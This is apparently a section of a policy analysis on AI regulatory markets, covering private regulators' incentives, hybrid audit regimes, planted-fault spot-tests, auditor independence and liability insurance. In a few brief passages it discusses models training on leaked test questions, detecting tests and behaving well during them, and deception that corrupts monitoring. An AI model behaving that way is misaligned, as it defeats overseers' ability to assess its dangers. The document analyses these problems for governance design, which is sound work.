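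The earlier condition for keeping a private regulator strict helps to explain why. Take the regulator whose licence is worth $50 million and who gains $4 million a year from leniency. If government always discovered leniency within a year, the regulator would lose far more than it gained. Now suppose discovery is still certain but takes nine years, about as long as it took New Zealand. If the regulator discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, leniency is profitable despite certain discovery, because nine years of extra profit are worth about $23 million today and the eventual loss of the licence only about $21 million.

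Delay in discovering harm matters more when technology changes quickly. New Zealand's builders used much the same risky designs for a decade, so the lessons were still useful when they came. AI developers often replace their models within months. If a private regulator's method missed a slow-acting harm, such as a chatbot gradually making its users more isolated, the regulator might approve several generations of models before anybody traced the harm to the first.

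Better data would have shortened some of these delays. New Zealand could have opened a sample of walls every year and compared the results for different inspectors, although owners would have disliked it. Utah's file reviews were a suitable method, but the state hardly used them. The cost was probably not prohibitive. The court later set the fee for a review at $2,000, all of which paid for the reviewing, so reviewing each of the 51 providers once would have cost about $102,000, not counting the staff time to arrange it.

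Data are not enough if a government cannot do without the regulator it wants to punish. Utah could remove providers fairly easily because their customers could still go to ordinary lawyers. New Zealand had no substitute for its councils, and the Legal Services Board has none for the SRA. A government with only two or three private regulators of advanced AI would be in a similar position to the Board, unless it kept enough staff and expertise to supervise a regulator's clients itself for a while.

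## Hybrid regimes: audited processes, proxy metrics and government spot-tests

A government with its own AI experts could test a private regulator's work while the licence is still running, as well as step in if the regulator fails. The main reply to the objection depends on this ability to test. Even without an outcome target, the government could audit each private regulator's procedures, track proxy metrics for its clients, and run its own spot-tests on a sample of those clients. None of these checks would measure the risk of a bioweapons attack, but a lenient regulator would have to get past all three, which should be harder than getting past one.

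### What each part adds, and how it fails alone

Process audits can be used even when outcomes cannot be measured, and they leave a record. If a private regulator has to log which attacks its testers tried, how long they spent and what they left out, officials can later find out why it missed something. An audit can also uncover a conflict of interest, which a test score would not reveal.

Nobody has settled what an AI audit should cover or what counts as a pass. In *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom*, Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) note that an auditor could examine a system's data, the way its developers tested it, or the company's management. They ask whether the pass mark should be 50, 80 or 81 per cent. They also worry that the organisations that train and certify AI auditors have a reason to make their courses quicker and cheaper. A licensing agency that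 relied on auditors' certificates could then face a race to the bottom among certifiers as well as among private regulators. Faveri and colleagues recommend minimum training requirements, which would exclude incompetent auditors but give nobody a reason to exceed the minimum.

Proxy metrics can cover every client and still leave private regulators free to choose their methods. If a regulator has perfect paperwork but its clients' chatbots keep giving dangerous answers, the scores will show it. But if a metric is used alone, developers have an incentive to train for the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test questions without consent. It also suggests adding marked text to the questions so auditors can later check whether a model was trained on them. These measures would help with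 leaked questions, but not with a model that detects that it is being tested on questions it has never seen.

Spot-tests give government evidence that neither the private regulator nor its client has selected, but they fail when there are too few. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019 after the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of its safety oversight to Boeing's own staff, whom it supervised through spot checks. Clark and Hadfield cite a 2015 government investigation of this kind of delegation. One FAA inspector was responsible for nearly 400 people who did manufacturing work on the agency's behalf, and had reviewed the work of nine of them in a year, so each person had roughly a 2 per cent chance of being checked. The investigators also found that oversight concentrated on checklists and minor paperwork errors instead of safety-critical systems, so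 even the spot checks had become procedural. The example shows that a power to spot-check achieves little if officials hardly use it, though it is a poor test of independent regulators because Boeing's certifiers were its own employees.

Process audits, proxy metrics and spot-tests are more useful together. Suppose a private regulator reports that a client's chatbot gives dangerous help in 1 per cent of attempts, and officials who run their own test on the same model get 8 per cent. From the scores alone, officials can tell only that at least one of the tests is wrong. The regulator's logs might show that its testers gave up early, used an outdated method or tested a different version of the model, and officials could then decide whether to punish the regulator or change the metric. Officials can also use spot-tests to correct the process audits. If regulators with long, detailed logs miss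 as much as regulators with sparse ones, officials can stop asking for long logs.

A hybrid regime works only if its checks make different mistakes. If a private regulator overlooks 30 per cent of serious flaws and government testers independently overlook 30 per cent, only 9 per cent will escape both, but nearly 30 per cent might escape if both use the same method.

Shared mistakes may become a bigger problem as AI systems take over more auditing. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades an auditor's independence by who controls and pays it, what technology it runs on and what evidence it uses. It grades the evidence by the weakest record on which the conclusion depends. In this analysis, auditors can detect one class of fault only with better evidence, and another only by running on different technology. If a government's testing software ran on the same AI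 model as the private regulator's, its tests would provide a much less independent second opinion.

### Whether the hybrid is a retreat

Clark and Hadfield's 2019 preprint already included random audits and deliberate attacks, which would weaken the criticism that supporters of regulatory markets have given up on outcomes and just added some inspections to ordinary accreditation. In their banking example, officials audit random samples of transactions from one private regulator's clients to find out how much money laundering gets through. In their drone example, officials try to break into the drones' algorithms or data to test whether the regulator's procedures hold up. Hadfield and Clark kept both examples in 2026, and a regulator that fails the government's tests may still lose its licence.

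A sample of bank transactions, however, estimates the outcome itself. If officials find laundering in 30 of 10,000 transactions, the rate is about 0.3 per cent, which they can compare with the government's limit (assuming they recognise laundering when they see it). Breaking into a drone is a proxy, because it shows that officials could do it but not how often criminals do. In the original plan, both kinds of test checked whether a private regulator had achieved a result. A hybrid regime for bioweapons has no measured result to compare with the test, so passing the test becomes the standard.

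The hybrid therefore uses the original tools but guarantees less, because the licence now secures only the quality that the agency can detect. Private regulators can still compete by cutting quality that the agency can't detect. The process audits depart further from the original design than the spot-tests do, since an agency that prescribes logs, staffing and a minimum testing time takes back some of the private regulators' freedom to choose their methods.

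### A test with planted faults

Officials who run ordinary spot-tests cannot be sure how many flaws they have missed. If they plant faults, they know exactly which ones the private regulator should find. They might alter a copy of a hiring tool so that it marks down older applicants, switch off one of a chatbot's filters, or delete a crash from a robotaxi company's log, and then see whether the regulator notices.

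Suppose government plants 20 faults a year among each regulator's clients. A strict regulator misses 10 per cent of them and a lax one misses 40 per cent, so on average they miss two and eight. If the misses are independent, the chance of exactly *k* misses is

C(20, *k*) × *m*^*k* × (1 − *m*)^(20 − *k*),

where *m* is the regulator's miss rate and C(20, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* faults from 20. The agency has to decide how many misses should trigger a review.

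| Misses that trigger a review | Chance of reviewing the strict regulator | Chance of reviewing the lax regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 32% | Over 99% |
| 4 or more | 13% | 98% |
| 5 or more | 4% | 95% |
| 6 or more | 1% | 87% |

Five looks like a sensible threshold. But if government licensed ten strict regulators, there would still be about a one-in-three chance each year that bad luck alone would trigger a review of at least one. The agency should therefore check the regulator's logs before punishing it, which is another reason to keep the process audits.

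Planted faults could make it much easier to meet the condition for keeping a regulator strict, *p* × *V* ≥ *g*. Even if only one review in ten ended with the loss of the licence, *p* would be about 9 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent when government could only wait for bioweapons attacks. A *p* of 9 per cent is just enough to keep a regulator strict if its licence is worth $50 million and leniency brings in $4 million a year. Bova and colleagues also had to assume that government discovers what a private regulator misses, which happens automatically when government planted the fault.

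The calculation makes the method look better than it is. Officials can plant only faults that someone has already thought of. A regulator that finds a disabled filter has shown that it checks filters, but not that it would find a new way around a working one. The score is probably a fair guide to effort but a much poorer guide to how many unknown dangers remain. The misses also may not be independent, because a regulator with one blind spot could miss a whole group of similar faults.

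The private regulator may also learn to recognise planted faults. If the lax regulator recognises half of them and takes as much care over those as a strict regulator would, its chance of a review falls from 95 to about 60 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the chance falls to 4 per cent, the same as for the strict regulator. Government would struggle to plant a fault in a company's systems without somebody at the company knowing, and a company that likes its lenient regulator has a reason to tip it off. Planting the fault in a separate copy of the system would keep it away from the public, which seems essential for a dangerous capability, but a copy that nobody uses is easier to recognise. An AI model that can detect tests might also behave well during them, so that the regulator's testers miss a planted tendency to misbehave.

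Officials need considerable skill to choose faults of the right difficulty. If the faults are so obvious that even the lax regulator misses only 5 per cent, its chance of five or more misses is about 0.3 per cent, and the agency learns nothing. If the faults are too hard, every regulator fails. Giving several regulators the same faults would help, because the agency could then compare their results without knowing in advance how hard the faults were.

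The test also needs a fair number of faults. If a regulator has only two clients and the agency can manage five faults a year, a two-miss rule would trigger a review of the lax regulator 66 per cent of the time and the strict one 8 per cent. That would still be useful over several years if the regulator and its methods stayed the same.

### Who should run which tests

To help decide which tests government should run itself, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines nine other auditing systems, including those for aircraft, medical software, radio equipment, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies tended to do more of the work when risks were uncertain and could hurt outsiders, checking was expensive, information was sensitive and there were only a few companies to check. Private auditors did more in large markets with routine tests,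 such as radio equipment, where there are far too many devices for officials to test every one.

Stein and colleagues apply this pattern to AI. They propose that public bodies take a direct part in the tests that matter most for public safety, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public oversight, would examine companies' governance and security and run standard tests that need only a model's answers. A regulatory market would therefore handle the more routine work. Government would do much of the bioweapons testing itself, although Hadfield and Clark used that task to illustrate how private regulators could compete.

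As Stein and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison shows how governments divide the work, but not whether the division succeeds. They class aviation among the industries where public bodies are highly involved, yet the FAA's involvement did not prevent the 737 MAX crashes. It seems safer to treat the nine industries as evidence of what governments find practical.

Stein and colleagues also estimate that a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public staff for AI audits, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen auditors. Brundage and colleagues think the specialised non-profits and government institutes that test advanced AI for safety probably employ only a few hundred people in total. Government and private regulators would be trying to hire many of the same people.

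Brundage and colleagues instead grade how much confidence an audit deserves. They propose four AI Assurance Levels and give very rough cost estimates.

| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Abilities that need skilled prompting, undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, hidden training runs and sophisticated fraud |
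| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

In January 2026 they recommended the first level for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, given heavy investment. The levels have one clear advantage over a certificate because each comes with a list of what it cannot detect. But the levels grade access, time and evidence, so a licence requiring level 2 would still be procedural, though demanding.

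For this reason, the body that supervises the auditors matters more than the levels. Brundage and colleagues want one modelled on the board that inspects the auditors of American public companies, with the power to revoke an auditor's credentials. Among other checks on quality, they suggest having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. They warn that rigid standards encourage box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop for a favourable opinion.

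The usual rules on auditor independence fit this market badly. In other fields, an auditor's independence is questioned when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. A private regulator would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15 per cent, and there may not be seven developers of the most advanced models for it to serve, let alone enough for its rivals. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the limit might have to be higher for AI, or that auditors could take on other clients. At level 3, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

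Anthropic, itself a developer, recommends in its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) that the largest developers regularly hire an independent evaluator. Each developer would write a risk report at least every six months. The evaluator would see the unredacted report, test the most capable models, question the developer, and publish a review stating whether it disagreed with the developer's estimate of the risk. This goes well beyond an audit of procedures because the evaluator has to judge how dangerous the models are.

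Anthropic also recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high, and that a common fund could pay the evaluators. The Gujarat trial is some evidence that this would help. However, Anthropic's example of a rating criterion is the rigour of an evaluator's public reasoning, and an evaluator can reason rigorously from a weak set of tests. An evaluator's score at finding planted faults would be a better criterion, at least for the kinds of fault that officials know how to plant.

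Anthropic's options for enforcement are more procedural than its plan for evaluators. An agency could act if the evaluator was not independent or qualified, if it had too little time or access, or if the developer or the evaluator had found a significant risk. It could not act simply because the evaluator reached the wrong conclusion. One optional safeguard against overreach would also bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of risk. If the evaluator approved a model and the government's own testers then found a serious danger, the agency could not restrict the model based on that finding. It would have to argue that the evaluator had been unqualified or short of time. The safeguard has a legitimate purpose, since officials could abuse a power to block models, but it would remove much of the value of spot-tests. Anthropic, as a developer, would also benefit from the limit.

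OpenAI had published a rival proposal eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises it for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how anyone would measure risk, set thresholds or build the institutions to assess models. Proposals for hybrid regimes generally have a similar gap. They now include quite detailed lists of what evaluators should receive, but only a few sentences on how an agency could test the evaluators.

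### Weil's dilemma

Spot-tests, planted faults and ratings all need capable officials. To keep private verifiers honest, a public body needs enough expertise to second-guess their technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. Weil argues that if government could reliably build such a body, much of the reason for relying on private expertise would disappear.

Checking a sample takes less work than checking everyone. Suppose ten private regulators oversee 1,000 companies that use AI in hiring. If a full assessment takes 20 working days, government would need 20,000 days a year to assess every company itself. If it instead planted 20 faults per regulator, at ten days each, it would need 2,000 days, a tenth of the work. Private regulators would do the other assessments, and the companies would pay for them. Hadfield and Clark make a similar point about the number of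 bodies government would have to supervise, though they accept that government would still need solid funding and more technical experts of its own.

Sampling reduces the labour an agency needs much more than the expertise, because even a tenth of the work requires skilled testers. This is a minor problem for hiring tools, because many people can learn to test them and the main difficulty is the number of companies, but it is a serious one for the most advanced models. If four developers share two private regulators, 20 invented faults a year for each regulator comes to ten per developer. Officials who could invent that many convincing faults for each developer's models could probably evaluate the models themselves.

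So the dilemma is strong only where there are few companies. Even there, private regulators might be worth having, because they could try methods officials had not thought of, pay salaries government cannot, and provide a second opinion. But they would then be supplementing government's own testing, whereas the original hope was that they would make up for its lack of expertise. Anthropic seems to expect something like this, since it says a government evaluator could eventually supplement or even replace the independent ones.

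### Insurance as an alternative

Weil proposes requiring AI developers to carry liability insurance and leaving verification to the insurers. An insurer would have to pay the claims if it underestimated a developer's risk, and would lose the client if it overestimated it. Insurers could hire the same experts as a private regulator or contract with an independent evaluator, and could refuse to continue cover until the developer fixed a problem. Government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed the usual rules of conduct, which Weil thinks it could do without judging which models are safe.

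The best evidence for this is the history of Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers, who lost money when electrical equipment burned down buildings. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, which looks like the same conflict of interest that worries critics of regulatory markets. Weil argues that people who buy a toaster want it strictly tested because it might hurt them. The victims of an AI-assisted attack, however, may never have been the developer's customers.

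Insurance replaces the outcome target with the cost of claims. Insurers pay claims as harms occur, so nobody has to decide in advance what rate of harm is acceptable, or prove that a private regulator caused harm to exceed that rate. This should work well for common harms such as chatbot errors, which some insurers already cover.

Insurers still face the measurement problem for rarer harms. Suppose a developer might cause $1 billion of damage, with a chance of 1 in 100 a year if it is careless and 1 in 1,000 if it is careful. Ignoring costs and profit, a fair annual premium would be $10 million for a careless developer and $1 million for a careful one. The insurer has to choose between them using the same inconclusive tests as everyone else. Weil says insurers can charge more when the evidence is unclear, which would reward developers for being easier to evaluate. But the developer will tend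 to buy from the most optimistic insurer, and even if it is careless, there is a 90 per cent chance that ten years will pass without a claim. Insurers have a better incentive than paid auditors to estimate rare risks correctly, but they may take a long time to find out that they were wrong.

Weil concedes that insurance does not work for the most extreme losses. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI-enabled catastrophe could cost as much or more. If the chance of a $16 trillion catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected loss to society is $1.6 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 million a year, and its premium would reflect less than a thousandth of the expected loss to society.

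For these losses, Weil would keep targeted public oversight, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. Other suggestions include making every leading developer pay a share when one of them causes a catastrophe, as American nuclear operators must, and awarding punitive damages after near misses. The last idea is attractive for measurement because near misses should be more common than catastrophes. Weil also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better security and containment, reduce the extreme risks too.

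That overlap is probably real, but the dilemma remains, because public oversight of extreme risks needs the kind of expert agency that Weil doubts government can reliably build. Even checking solvency may take more knowledge of AI than Weil suggests, since an official judging whether an insurer has enough capital must roughly estimate how many claims one faulty model could cause at once. Insurance looks more promising as an addition to a hybrid regime than as a replacement for it. If insurers chose and paid the private regulators, for instance, developers could no longer reward a lenient one directly.

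### What competition can still improve

Under a hybrid, competition is most likely to work on cost. Suppose two private regulators each find 18 of 20 planted faults, but one charges $600,000 for an assessment and the other, having automated much of the work, charges $300,000. The cheaper one will win clients, and the public loses nothing that the agency can test for. But the cheaper regulator may have saved money by looking only for the sorts of fault that officials plant. This is the multitask problem again, with planted faults as the measured task. Officials can reduce it by changing the faults every year, but they cannot eliminate it.

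A simple pass mark gives regulators little reason to exceed it. A regulator that cut its miss rate from 10 to 5 per cent would reduce its yearly chance of a review from about 4 to 0.3 per cent, which may not be worth much expense. If developers, insurers or the public cared about scores, publishing them would give regulators more reason to improve. If not, government could send more clients to the regulators with the best scores. Regulators would then compete to satisfy the agency instead of the developers. This gives up the customer choice in the original proposal but still rewards good work.

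Competition in new methods was the main attraction of regulatory markets, but it is harder to preserve. A private regulator that invents a way of finding a previously unknown danger gets no credit for it in a test made of known faults. Government could fix this by adding each newly discovered danger to the next year's planted faults. The inventor would already be able to find it, and its rivals would have to catch up or lose marks. Officials would also learn from the market, as Hadfield and Clark hoped. This arrangement would work only if private regulators could report what they found without their clients' permission.

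*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that in a voluntary scheme, private bodies would compete with one another, and the scheme itself would also compete with the existing legal system. Developers could stay out if the requirements were too demanding. This would limit pointless paperwork to some extent, but it is also hard for a scheme to be strict with developers it has to attract.

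If government inspections cannot lead to a private regulator losing its licence, a hybrid regime is just accreditation with inspections added. Medicare's re-inspections of accredited hospitals came close to this, because the government could not easily do without the largest accreditor, whatever the inspections found. A licensing agency for AI could face the same problem if the law let it revoke a licence only for poor record-keeping or conflicts of interest, or if nobody else could take over the regulator's clients.

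The simplest test of whether a hybrid scheme goes beyond ordinary accreditation is how it would treat a private regulator that has qualified staff, complete files and no conflicts of interest, but misses eight of 20 planted faults every year. It does if that regulator would lose its licence, or at least lose clients to a regulator that misses two. However many faults the agency plants, the scheme is still accreditation if the agency would ask for an improvement plan and renew the licence once the plan was on file.
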